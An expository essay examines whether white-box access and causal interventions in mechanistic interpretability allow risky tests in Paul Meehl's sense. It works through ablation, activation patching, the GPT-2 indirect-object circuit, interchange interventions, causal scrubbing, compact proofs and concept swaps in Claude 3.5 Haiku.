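# Do white-box access and causal interventions give the science of neural networks risky tests?

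## What makes a test risky, and what can be done to a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers pick something a network does, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, then look for the internal parts responsible and try to say what each part contributes. The result is a causal claim about a mechanism, like a physiologist's account of the kidney or a psychologist's account of short-term memory.

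Researchers who study neural networks have one large advantage over physiologists and psychologists. A trained network is a file of numbers. Anyone who has the file can copy it, run it twice on the same input with the same result, read every intermediate quantity, and overwrite any of those quantities mid-run to see what changes. This is called white-box access, in contrast to black-box access, where an outsider sees only the inputs and outputs. White-box access doesn't guarantee that claims about networks face harder tests than claims about people, because how hard a test is depends on what the researcher predicted as well as on how good the instruments are. A psychologist made this point about his own field in 1967, and much of his argument applies to networks too.

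### Predictions that could hardly fail

Suppose a theory of the climate implies that it will rain at some time next April. Rain in April wouldn't make the theory more credible, since it would have rained anyway. Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, compares this forecast with increasingly risky ones. A forecast of more rain in April than in May is hardly better, however small the p-value that comes with it. A correct forecast of rain on exactly 7 of the 30 days might attract some attention, though luck is still a good explanation. Luck is a much worse explanation if the forecaster names the 7 days correctly, because there are about two million ways to choose 7 days out of 30. If the forecaster also gets the inches of rain right for each of those days, within a reasonable tolerance, the theory deserves attention even from people who suspect that some of it is false.

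Meehl took the underlying idea from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that observations never prove a theory and that scientists should expose their theories to refutation instead. A theory is false if an observation it implies fails to appear, but it may still be false if the observation does appear, because something else may have produced it. So on Popper's account, a successful prediction counts in a theory's favor only to the extent that the test risked refuting the theory. Meehl points out that a Bayesian who rejects Popper's philosophy reaches the same conclusion. Suppose a Bayesian gives a theory a 10% chance of being true, and the theory implies some result for certain. If the result had a 50% chance of appearing even if the theory were false, seeing it raises the theory's probability to about 18%. If that chance was only 1%, the probability rises to about 92%.

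A test is risky if its predicted result would be improbable if the claim under test were false. The risk depends on both the prediction and the background knowledge, so nobody can judge it from the apparatus alone.

### Why better data can make a test easier

Most theories in the psychology that Meehl knew could make only directional predictions, which say which way a quantity will move, such as that one group will score higher than another. Theories in physics more often make point predictions, which give one value or a range that is narrow compared with what was possible. Meehl (1967) argued in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* that this difference reverses the effect of better measurement.

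The standard procedure starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that two groups do not differ at all on whatever the researcher is measuring. If the observed difference would be very unlikely under that assumption, the researcher rejects it and counts the rejection as support for the theory that implied a difference in that direction. But the null hypothesis is practically always false, because two groups of people would have exactly the same average on a trait only if all its causes balanced out exactly between them. A researcher with enough data will therefore almost always find a difference, though it may be minute.

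Meehl then imagines two urns, one holding every possible theory about some subject, such as how animals learn, and the other holding every possible experiment. He draws one of each at random and arbitrarily declares that the theory implies a higher score for the experimental group. The true difference will run that way in half of the experiments. With perfect data, every one of those differences will show up as a significant result in the predicted direction, so a theory with no merit succeeds half the time. With poor data, it succeeds less often because some true differences go undetected. Improving the experiment therefore raises the worthless theory's success rate towards one half.

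In physics, the same improvement has the opposite effect. The theory predicts a value, and the measured value has to fall within the margin of error around it. Better instruments and more observations shrink that margin, so a theory that has nothing to do with reality becomes less likely to pass the test. In the limit, its chance of passing is close to zero.

Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, later put realistic numbers on the psychologist's case. He supposed that any two traits picked at random correlate at about 0.30, and that a study compares two groups of 37 people, which was typical of the journals he looked through. If a researcher splits people at the median on one trait, the halves should differ by about half a standard deviation on the other, and the study has about a 64% chance of detecting that difference. A worthless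 theory that predicts the direction at random is right half the time, so it gets a significant result in its favor about one time in three, rather than the one in twenty that the conventional 5% threshold seems to imply. By the same arithmetic, quadrupling the sample raises the detection rate above 99%, and the worthless theory passes almost exactly half its tests. For a physicist, quadrupling the sample would instead halve the range of results that fit the prediction.

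Survey data make the assumption of 0.30 less pessimistic than it may look. Meehl held that in the soft areas of psychology everything correlates with everything else to some extent, and he called this background of real but uninformative correlation the "crud factor". His favourite evidence was a questionnaire completed by 57,000 Minnesota high-school seniors in 1966. He and David Lykken cross-tabulated 45 variables, including birth order, religious denomination, career plans and whether the student liked to cook. Of the 990 pairs, 92% showed a statistically significant association. Meehl insists that these associations are real features of the population, each with some tangled causal explanation, and not flukes of sampling. A researcher who assigned theories to pairs of variables at random would therefore collect many confirmations.

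Overwriting part of a network is an experiment in the strictest sense, so it matters whether the argument applies to experiments. In 1967 Meehl thought it did, though with smaller effects, since almost anything one does to a person changes arousal or attention a little. He was willing to bet that, in a large enough sample, hungry people would differ from fed people at naming colours, though no interesting theory connects hunger with colour naming. By 1990 he had changed his position and wrote that the crud factor does not apply to purely experimental studies, while noting that Lykken and several graduate students thought him too cautious. In a network, an experimenter can check how common such effects are by altering randomly chosen parts and recording how often the output changes.

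### What a failed prediction refutes

Popper's logic has a well-known problem when a prediction fails, because no theory implies an observation on its own. Deriving a prediction from a theory also requires further assumptions, called auxiliary assumptions, and the prediction may fail because one of these is false. Meehl writes this as (T · A · C) → O, meaning that the theory (T), the auxiliaries (A) and the conditions of the experiment (C) together imply the observation (O). If O does not occur, it follows only that at least one of the three is false.

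One of Meehl's examples concerns a theory about how introverts and extraverts differ in their need for company under stress. The experimenter makes students anxious by telling them, falsely, that they failed an exam, then scores the stories they tell about a set of pictures for signs of wanting company. If the predicted difference does not appear, the theory may be wrong, but it may also be that the stories do not measure the wish for company, that the weak students expected to fail and felt little anxiety, or that the good students did not believe the news and were angry instead. Meehl judges these assumptions to be arguably as doubtful as the theory. Three independent assumptions that are each 80% likely are all true only about half the time, so a failed prediction is rather weak evidence against the theory.

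This makes refutation easy to avoid, and Meehl was scathing about researchers who made a career of avoiding it. An assumption blamed for one experiment's failure becomes the topic of the next experiment, which relies on new assumptions of its own, and a long series of papers can appear without ever putting the theory at risk. Still, he did not think that blaming an auxiliary was always cheating. He discusses this more fully in *Appraising and Amending Theories*, another 1990 paper, which an online summary (2025) condenses. He argues that the defence is reasonable when the theory already has "money in the bank", meaning that it has correctly predicted things that would be a "damn strange coincidence" if it were false. The repair should also grow out of the theory's own core and lead to new predictions that then pass, rather than only absorb the failure.

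### Putting a number on risk

Meehl wanted a measure that would reward a theory both for going out on a limb and for landing close. It needs a scale, because an error of a thousand miles is ruinous for the distance between two cities and trivial for the distance to a star. His scale is the Spielraum, a German word for leeway, by which he meant the range of results that were plausible before the test. The corroboration index, as Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, sets it out, is

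C = (1 − deviation / Spielraum) × (1 − tolerance / Spielraum)

The tolerance is the width of the range the theory allows. The deviation is the distance from the measured value to the nearest edge of that range, or zero if the value falls inside it.

A correlation can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so its Spielraum is 2. Suppose one theory implies only that a correlation is positive, another implies that it lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the measured value is 0.4. The directional theory's prediction is correct, with a deviation of 0 and a tolerance of 1, so it scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The narrow theory misses by 0.1 and has a tolerance of 0.2, so it scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Meehl intended the narrow theory to score higher in such cases. He thought a near miss by a precise theory was better evidence of some truth in the theory than a correct prediction that half of all possible results would have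 satisfied.

| Prediction | Measured value | Closeness × intolerance | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 0.4 | 1 × 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.95 × 0.9 | 0.855 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 × 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.7 × 0.9 | 0.63 |

In the last row, the narrow theory implied a modest positive correlation and the data showed a strong negative one, yet the narrow theory still scores higher than the directional theory did for a correct prediction. Its score would drop below 0.5 only if the measured value fell below about −0.79. Hogarty (2000), in *Risky Predictions and Damn Strange Coincidences*, found the same tendency in simulations, where the precision of a prediction affected the index far more than its accuracy did. Sample size hardly affected the average value of the index, so theories at least don't pass more easily as data accumulate. Meehl himself called the index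 rough and tentative. It works well for making researchers state their tolerance and their Spielraum, but badly for ranking theories.

Others have set different standards for how precise a prediction must be. Witte, Stanciu and Zenker, in *Predicted as observed?*, hold that a theory must predict an effect of a specific size, so that the observed size can be compared with it. Meehl would also accept a range, an ordering, or the shape of a curve from a theory too new to predict a number. Serlin and Lapsley, in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, answered Meehl's paradox with the good-enough principle: the researcher decides beforehand how far a result may fall from the prediction and still count as agreement. Some such margin seems unavoidable, because every theory is slightly wrong, and with perfect precision and no margin every point prediction would fail.

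The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo applies a related notion, severity, to the whole procedure behind a result. A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the procedure would very probably have produced worse agreement had the claim been false. *Tests of Statistical Significance Made Sound* (Haig, 2016) places this approach within the broader effort to detect and control error in science. Severity and Meehl's index can differ when a researcher tries twenty analyses and reports only the one that fits. The index may be high, because it depends only on the reported interval and the reported value. The severity is low, because twenty attempts would probably have produced a fit even if the claim were false.

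### What goes on inside a small language model

Researchers have tried many of these methods on GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny compared with current models. Given a piece of text, it computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word).

The network first turns each token of the input into a list of 768 numbers. Twelve layers then revise these lists in turn. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, for a total of 144, and a block called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each token's list separately. Only the attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, then adds information from those tokens to the token's list in proportion to the weights. When most of the weight falls on one earlier token, researchers say that the head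 attends to that token. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's list into a score, called a logit, for each of about 50,000 possible next tokens. The network assigns higher probabilities to tokens with higher logits.

Training fixed the network's parameters, so they stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers that a part of the network produces while processing a given input, and they change with the input. An experimenter reads and overwrites these activations.

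In Meehl's terms, the setting is close to ideal. The network does not get tired or guess what the experimenter wants, and the only sampling error comes from the choice of prompts, which a script can generate by the hundred thousand. Such precision is excellent for testing a point prediction, but it lets a worthless directional prediction succeed half the time if nearly every part of the network has some effect on nearly every output. All the heads add their results to the same running lists, so there is little reason to expect that removing one would leave a score exactly unchanged.

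### A sentence about Mary and John

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", an English speaker continues with "Mary". John, the subject of the second clause, appears twice, and Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. Picking the right name is therefore called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small does it.

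They scored the network by its logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so a positive value means that the right name is more probable. The average was 3.56 over more than 100,000 prompts built from templates with different names, places and objects. A prompt with that score makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The network gave the right name the higher probability in 99.3% of cases. The score ignores all other possible next words, however, and the right name got on average only about half of the total probability.

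Researchers can test whether a component, such as a head, matters by ablating it, which means removing its contribution by replacing its activation with something uninformative. Three kinds of replacement are common.

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. It is simple, but zero is rarely a normal value for that part of the network, and later layers may respond oddly to a list they would never receive in ordinary use.
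- Mean ablation uses the component's average over some set of reference prompts. Wang and colleagues took theirs from prompts with the same templates but three unrelated names, so that no name was the right answer. The average keeps what all such sentences have in common and loses the information about who did what.
- Resample ablation uses the activation from another prompt, drawn at random. That is a value the network really produces, though it brings along whatever the other prompt was about, and so experimenters average over many draws.

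The choice of ablation method affects the size of the result. In an invented example, a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference on the Mary and John prompt, 0.5 on average over the reference prompts, and −1.0 on a prompt drawn at random. If nothing downstream reacts, zero ablation lowers the score by 2.0, mean ablation by 1.5 and this resample by 3.0. The claim that the head helps holds under all three methods, but a claim about how much it helps has to be reported with the method used.

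In activation patching, a more targeted operation, the experimenter runs the network on two prompts, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures the change in the output. For example, the original prompt can be paired with a variant that differs in one word, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is now "John". Both are still scored as "Mary" minus "John", so the original might score 3.5 and the variant −3.5. The experimenter then runs the variant again, but replaces the output of one head with what that head produced on the original. If the score rises to −1.4, the patch has recovered 2.1 of the 7 points that separate the two runs, or 30%. Because the prompts are otherwise identical, the experimenter knows fairly well what information the patch carried, which is seldom true of an ablation. Copying from the variant into the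 original shows how much damage the wrong information does. In a stricter version, the interchange intervention, the experimenter also states an algorithm and derives from it exactly what the new output must be.

### The circuit, and how well it fits

Wang and colleagues mostly used a refinement called path patching, which changes what one component passes to a particular later component without changing its other effects. Working backwards from the output, they arrived at a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a task. Their circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads, in seven groups. The core of their explanation has three steps.

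1. At the second "John", a group of *duplicate token heads* attends to the first "John" and adds the information that this name has occurred before. Two other groups, *previous token heads* and *induction heads*, deliver much the same information by a longer route.
2. At the final word, "to", four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) attend to the second "John". What they add steers later heads away from the repeated name.
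3. Three *name mover heads*, also at "to", then attend mainly to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it into the output, which raises its logit.

The remaining two groups fit this account less well. *Negative name mover heads* make the right answer less likely, the opposite of what name movers do. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads might keep the network from being too confident when it is wrong, but did not establish this. *Backup name mover heads* do little on an ordinary run.

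Researchers usually judge such an account by its faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour on the task when the rest of the network is ablated. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every attention head outside the circuit and found that the average logit difference came within 0.46 of the full network's 3.56, which they report as 87% of the network's performance. Because faithfulness measures closeness, a higher logit difference is not always better. A circuit that left out the negative name movers could exceed the full network's logit difference and be a worse description of it.

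The 87% was measured on the same kind of prompts that Wang and colleagues had used to find the circuit, and nobody had predicted the figure in advance. A high value is also easy to get if the circuit is large enough, since the whole network is perfectly faithful to itself. Wang and colleagues therefore added two more criteria. Completeness requires that the circuit and the full network respond alike when the experimenter knocks out the same heads in both, and minimality requires that every head in the circuit contribute to the circuit's performance. Other researchers have since run the circuit on altered prompts, a test it is less likely to pass merely because of how it was constructed.

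One episode in the work fits Meehl's scheme closely. If the name movers write the answer, then removing all three should severely reduce performance. Wang and colleagues removed them, and the logit difference fell by only about 5%. Strictly, the prediction had failed. But it also depended on the auxiliary assumption that the other heads would behave as before, and they attributed the failure to that assumption. They traced which heads now contributed to the answer and found eight backup name movers, which copy the right name when the ordinary name movers are gone.

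That repair was better than most of those Meehl complained about, because the backup heads are specific parts that anyone with the file can examine, and the researchers used the same access that produced the awkward result to find where the missing effect had gone. But it was made after the fact, to a theory that had not implied any backups. It also weakened a whole class of later tests, because once heads can stand in for one another, a small effect from an ablation no longer counts strongly against the claim that the ablated head does the job in a normal run. A researcher who wants that claim to be refutable has to say beforehand how much compensation to expect.

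## The view that exact intervention allows severe tests

Optimists about the field base their case on the access that let Wang and colleagues find the backup heads. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) make the boldest claim in *Causal Abstraction*. They argue that a network, unlike the weather, brains or economies, has small parts that a researcher can measure and change with perfect precision, and that claims about its structure can therefore meet "the highest standard of rigorous falsification through experimentation".

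Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, develop this position in more detail. They find networks strange to study because a network is a mathematical function, yet people have to experiment on it to learn how it works. They consider these experiments ideal, since observations are exact, repetitions give identical results, and a researcher can intervene at any point. They compare the researcher to a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces and can move each atom at will.

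They also make falsifiability part of the definition of the field. On their account, a mechanistic explanation must concern the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, give a causal chain without gaps, and be falsifiable. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they take "falsifiable" to mean that the explanation yields testable predictions.

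That condition is easy to meet. "Removing this head will change the output" is a testable prediction, but it would come true for almost any head. The companion paper covers this separately under precision, which is how far an explanation concentrates its predictions on a small part of what researchers could observe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect precision with risky prediction, but they treat it as a reason to prefer one valid explanation to another, and an explanation can be valid without being very precise. So the definition alone does not guarantee severe tests. The optimists need to show that exact access lets researchers make narrow predictions that would probably fail if the claim being tested were false.

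### What exact access removes, and what it leaves

Meehl's experimenter, who told students they had failed an exam and then scored their stories, faced four difficulties that a network researcher does not.

- Measurement was noisy and indirect, whereas a network researcher reads the activation itself.
- The subjects changed. A student who has heard the bad news cannot return to the state before it. A network can process the same input with and without an intervention, so it serves as its own control group.
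- Ethics limited the experiment. No psychologist may disable regions of a student's brain one at a time, but anyone with a computer can ablate each head in GPT-2 small as often as they like.
- Nobody knew the wiring. A network's file lists every connection, so a researcher knows which parts can possibly influence which others.

Exact intervention helps with failed predictions as much as with successful ones, because it removes many of the auxiliary assumptions that protected psychological theories from refutation. A researcher whose prediction fails cannot blame distracted subjects or an unlucky sample, and a sceptic can rerun the experiment the same afternoon.

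Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the variables in a mechanistic explanation, which researchers call features, are usually not single neurons or parameters. Researchers have to posit them, much as physicists posited subatomic particles. To test the claim that a network stores a sum, a researcher must also assume where and how the network encodes the sum, and a failed test may refute only that assumption.

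The tools also depend on assumptions. Many researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a long list. Using one means assuming that features are rarely active and that they add up linearly. If either assumption is wrong for some feature, the autoencoder may miss that feature, even if the activations are measured exactly.

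Exact measurement doesn't settle how close a fit has to be, either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that one also needs a given metric. The scale of precision is the tolerance in Meehl's index, and the researcher still has to choose it. As Meehl showed, better measurement does not make a vague prediction riskier.

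### Swapping a stored value

The interchange intervention is the optimists' best answer to that last problem, because it lets researchers predict what the output will change to, not only that it will change. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) set out the procedure in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, using the example of a network that adds three numbers. The general procedure has six steps.

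1. State an algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour, including the intermediate values it computes.
2. Assign each intermediate value to a place in the network.
3. Choose two inputs, a base and a source. Work out what the algorithm would answer on the base if one intermediate value came from the source instead.
4. Run the network on the source and record the activation at the assigned place.
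5. Run the network on the base, overwrite that place with the recorded activation, and let the rest of the network continue.
6. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's.

An invented example shows how much the third step matters. Suppose a network adds three numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so every answer is a whole number from 0 to 112. The claimed algorithm adds the first two, stores the result at a certain place, and then adds the third.

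Suppose the base input is 20, 50 and 7, for which the right answer is 77, and the source input is 90, 60 and 5. The source's first two numbers add up to 150, which leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 113, so its right answer is 42. If the claim is right, overwriting the place during the base run replaces a stored 70 with a stored 37. The network should then add the base's third number, 7, and answer 44. That is the wrong answer for both inputs, and we would not expect it unless something like the claimed value had been transferred. Other hypotheses about what the place stores predict different answers.

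| What the place holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 44 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 77 |
| The final answer | 42 |
| Only the first number | 34 |
| Only the second number | 87 |

If the claim were false and all 113 answers were equally likely, the network would answer 44 less than 1% of the time. A prediction that gave only the direction of the change, such as a lower answer, would come true about half the time.

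The figure of 1 in 113 makes the test look slightly more severe than it is, because the results expected under false claims are not spread evenly over the possible answers. If the network ignores the chosen place, the swap will always give 77. Had the source's first two numbers also added up to 70, the claimed algorithm would have predicted 77 too, and the swap would have tested nothing. A careful experimenter therefore picks pairs of inputs for which rival explanations predict different answers. Some rivals survive any choice of pair, however. For example, a place that held the first two numbers separately, before they were added, would also produce 44.

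### Counting the swaps that work

Real networks seldom pass every swap, so researchers report a rate. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the percentage of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps with matching outputs / all swaps tried

The same paper describes a small network that gives the right answer on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs but uses the wrong mechanism. Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and the algorithm has two intermediate values to swap, so there are 32 possible swaps. The network disagrees with the algorithm on six of them and scores 81.25%. Nobody could have detected the mismatch from the ordinary outputs. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural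 Representations* (2023) gives a similar example and points out that the comparison is a fair test because a researcher knows the algorithm's answer to a swap ahead of time, but not the network's.

A score can only be judged against what a false claim would score. In the modulo-113 example, guessing would score about 0.9%. With only two possible outputs, guessing would score 50%, and a place that has no effect on the output could score higher if the claim predicts no change for most swaps. An accuracy of 80% would therefore be remarkable in the modulo-113 example, but it might be worthless as evidence when there are only two outputs.

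Geiger and colleagues ran into this problem in 2021 when they moved from addition to language. The task was to say whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither, for artificial sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not". The proposed algorithm works out how matching phrases relate to each other, then combines those relations step by step. They tested this proposal on two networks. One was built on Google's language model BERT and got 88% of the test sentences right, while the other used an older design, the LSTM, and got 46%.

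They tried every ordered pair of 1,000 examples, making a million swaps for each combination of intermediate value and place. For almost every intermediate value, they found a sizeable group of examples within which all the swaps worked in the BERT network. The groups were much smaller in the LSTM. They also compared the swaps with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read some property off the activations. The probes could recover the relation between two noun phrases from nearly every place the researchers tried, but swapping worked at only a few. A network can contain information it doesn't use, and swaps were much better than probes at distinguishing this from information it does use.

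This is good evidence that interchange interventions are harder to pass than earlier methods, but weaker evidence for the particular algorithm. The algorithm fixed the predicted answer for each swap in advance, but the researchers chose the place in the network and the group of examples afterwards, by looking for where the swaps succeeded. There were also only three possible answers. To exclude empty successes, the researchers required each group to include a pair for which the algorithm predicted a changed answer, but one such pair was enough. In Mayo's terms, each swap was a fairly severe test, but searching for successful swaps made the whole procedure less severe.

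Because a network may spread one value over many neurons, later versions look for it along combined directions in the activations. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, matches each intermediate value to a set of such directions. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes how an optimiser adjusts the directions until swaps give the answers specified by the algorithm. Success on the input pairs used in this search shows only that the optimisation worked, so the risky prediction is about pairs that the search did not use.

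Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. They argue that interchange intervention accuracy compares final answers and does not directly check whether the intermediate steps match. Of the four checks they propose, two compare the network's intermediate values with the algorithm's at each stage, and two replace stages of the network with the corresponding stages of the algorithm to see whether the output stays the same. In the modulo-113 example, a researcher would decode the activation to check whether it represents 37, and then write in a 37 they had constructed instead of one copied from another run.

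Each kind of check has two versions. One tests a single step in isolation, and the other runs the algorithm from the start up to that step, so errors can accumulate. An algorithm with ten steps, each wrong on 1% of inputs, could be wrong on as many as 10% overall. Palumbo and colleagues estimate all the error rates on test inputs and attach confidence intervals. They applied the checks to a published analysis of a network that does modular addition, and to a small network of their own that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses can be true. A researcher who adopts the scheme has to state what error rate to allow.

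### Swapping everything the hypothesis permits

In an interchange intervention, researchers change a value and predict a new answer, whereas in causal scrubbing they swap as much as the hypothesis permits and predict that the answer will stay the same. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, introduced the scrubbing method in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) to replace each team's improvised checks with a standard test.

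In the adding network, the hypothesis is that only the sum of the first two numbers matters at the chosen place. Replacing the activation from the input 20, 50 and 7 with the one from 100, 83 and 2 should then leave the answer at 77, because 183 also leaves a remainder of 70. If an activation doesn't matter at all under the hypothesis, its replacement can come from any input. The researcher works backwards from the output, picks every replacement at random from the inputs that the hypothesis allows, and makes all the swaps in the same run, then measures how much of the network's performance is left after many such runs.

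The hypothesis that everything matters permits no swaps and keeps 100% of the performance. Each further claim permits more swaps and gives the hypothesis another way to fail. Redwood Research saw this in a small network that judges whether a string of parentheses balances. Their basic claim was that three heads carry the answer to the output, with two checking that the string opens properly and has equal numbers of each bracket, and the third checking that no bracket closes before it opens. Scrubbing on that claim left 93% of the performance. Adding a claim about how the first two heads get their information lowered this to 88%, and adding one about the third head instead lowered it to 84%. With all the claims together, 72% remained.

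Their better-known test concerned induction heads, which help a network continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Mr. Dursley" has appeared and the network reaches "Mrs. Durs", an induction head can supply "ley". In the standard explanation, a head in an early layer first passes each token's identity to the next token, so the earlier "ley" carries the information that "urs" came just before it. The induction head, working at the second "urs", then finds the token that carries this information, "ley", and copies it.

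*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes the test on a language model with two layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. The researchers first set a scale using the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the next token. On text where induction was likely to help, the intact network had a loss of 0.160. When they fed the induction heads activations from unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. A perfect hypothesis would recover the whole difference of 0.053.

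The researchers then divided the standard explanation into three claims. Scrubbing recovered 90% of the difference for the claim about what the head copies, 79% for the claim about what earlier tokens offer for matching, and 51% for the claim about what the head looks for. It recovered 35% for all three together. The researchers revised the hypothesis four times.

| Hypothesis | Loss difference recovered |
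|---|---|
| The standard explanation | 35% |
| First revision: also use the average effect of the first-layer heads | 62% |
| Second: match on the last three tokens instead of one | 76% |
| Third: leave four first-layer heads unscrubbed when matching | 91% |
| Fourth: treat three of those heads as attending only to the current token | 86% |

They preferred the fourth revision to the third, despite the lower score, because it claimed more about what the heads do.

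The 35% is probably the best single result for the optimists. The standard explanation was plausible and well known, and its parts seemed sound when tested one at a time. It would have passed a directional test, since 35% is well above zero. A test of everything it implied exposed a large gap, and the researchers could then trace the source of the missing performance.

But it is hard to say what the result refuted. Strictly, the hypothesis predicts 100%, but the researchers admit that in practice they are willing to accept hypotheses that score lower, which they call an inconsistency in their approach. They set no pass mark. The 35% didn't surprise them either. They had described the experiment to some of the people who published the standard explanation and asked them to guess the result, and the guesses were in roughly the right range. Those guesses were the closest thing to a numerical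 prediction fixed in advance, and they came from people who evidently never thought the simple account was complete.

The 86% should count for less than the 35%, because the researchers reached it by revising the hypothesis after seeing the earlier scores, using the same kind of text and the same replacement texts throughout. It measures how well the final hypothesis fits. They would have tested that hypothesis if they had then scored it on another network or a new body of text, with a minimum score stated beforehand.

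Redwood Research also warn that a false hypothesis can pass. If a hypothesis leaves out heads like the negative name movers, the experimenter is allowed to scramble them, and the hypothesis scores higher as a result. Redwood Research suggest letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever it changes the score most, so that a hypothesis can't score higher by leaving things out.

### Turning a mechanism into a guarantee

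Swapping experiments test only a sample of inputs, however many are run. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used a mechanism to prove a result that covers every input.

The researchers trained 151 networks, each with one layer and one attention head, to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network started from different random weights. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The researchers analyzed one network and found a simple mechanism in which the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. They then took the same measurements in all 151 networks, and the results fit the mechanism. The description was a real prediction about the other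 150 networks, though these had the same design and training task as the first.

The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million inputs. This requires no understanding of the network, but the computation grows very quickly with longer inputs or more possible numbers. Knowing the mechanism makes a shorter proof possible. Gross and colleagues proved that if a network of this design is right on certain simpler inputs, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the mixed input that combines them. Because the order of the numbers has little effect on the mechanism, the proof can assume the worst order for each combination and skip the others. It then needs to examine on the order of 64³ cases instead of 64⁴.

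Still shorter proofs use the rest of the mechanism. How much attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size, so a proof can replace a large table of attention scores with one simple pattern plus a small remainder. The proof assumes that the remainder takes whatever value would do the most damage, which avoids examining it in detail. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. It is harsher than zero, mean or resample ablation, because those methods do not choose values to make the network fail.

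| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler inputs (cubic) | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full mechanism (sub-cubic) | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantees are averages over the 151 networks, and no network can do worse than its own guarantee. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, and the shorter ones generally gave weaker guarantees.

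A guarantee of 95.3% with less than a millionth of the full computation would be very unlikely if the researchers had misunderstood which parts of the network matter, since the proof assumes the worst case for much of what it does not examine. By the standard of risk, this is an impressive success. But the guarantee concerns accuracy, and the proof that uses no mechanism gives the best guarantee, so the evidence for the mechanism is how much computation it saves. Gross and colleagues also found that the shorter proofs gave better guarantees for networks that fitted the simple attention pattern more closely, as one would expect if the guarantee reflects the explanation's accuracy.

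A poor guarantee is much less informative than a good one. Leaving one algebraic trick out of the sub-cubic proof lowered the guaranteed accuracy from 70.2% to 34.9%, even though the networks and their mechanism were the same. This reverses Popper's asymmetry, because a success proves something, while a failure may only mean that the proof's algebra could be improved.

The method has so far worked only on very small networks. These had no MLP layers, and running every case for comparison was feasible only for inputs of up to four numbers. The main obstacle to larger networks is how errors add up in the proof. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the network's matrices separately, each simplification introduced a small error, and the proof had to assume that these errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which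 made the guarantee useless. The researchers suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't accumulate in practice. This problem can arise in many more places in a deep network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still consider compact proofs promising because they reward several qualities of a good explanation. Other researchers have since extended the method to networks that learn group multiplication.

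### Swapping concepts in a commercial model

Nobody can yet prove anything comparable about a commercial language model, but researchers can still perform swaps in one. Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic report such experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They first built a stand-in for the network that is easier to interpret because its features often correspond to recognisable concepts. They then traced which features influenced which others on a particular prompt.

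One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". The trace suggested that the model went from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

This test resembles the modulo-113 swap in the most important respect, because the answer was fixed before anyone ran the experiment. Here geography determined it, and the model had tens of thousands of possible next tokens. The result also counts against the explanation that the California features merely encouraged words connected with California, since "Los Angeles" would then have been just as natural. "Sacramento" suggests that the model used the state to look up its capital.

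The hypothesis left other parts of the experiment open. The researchers decided which features to group together as "Texas" after they had seen the trace, and they chose how strongly to suppress one group and activate the other. The claim that the model represents Texas as an intermediate step in reaching "Austin" does not imply any particular strength. Someone who tries several strengths and reports the one that works makes the prediction easier to fulfil, even though only "Sacramento" would count as a success.

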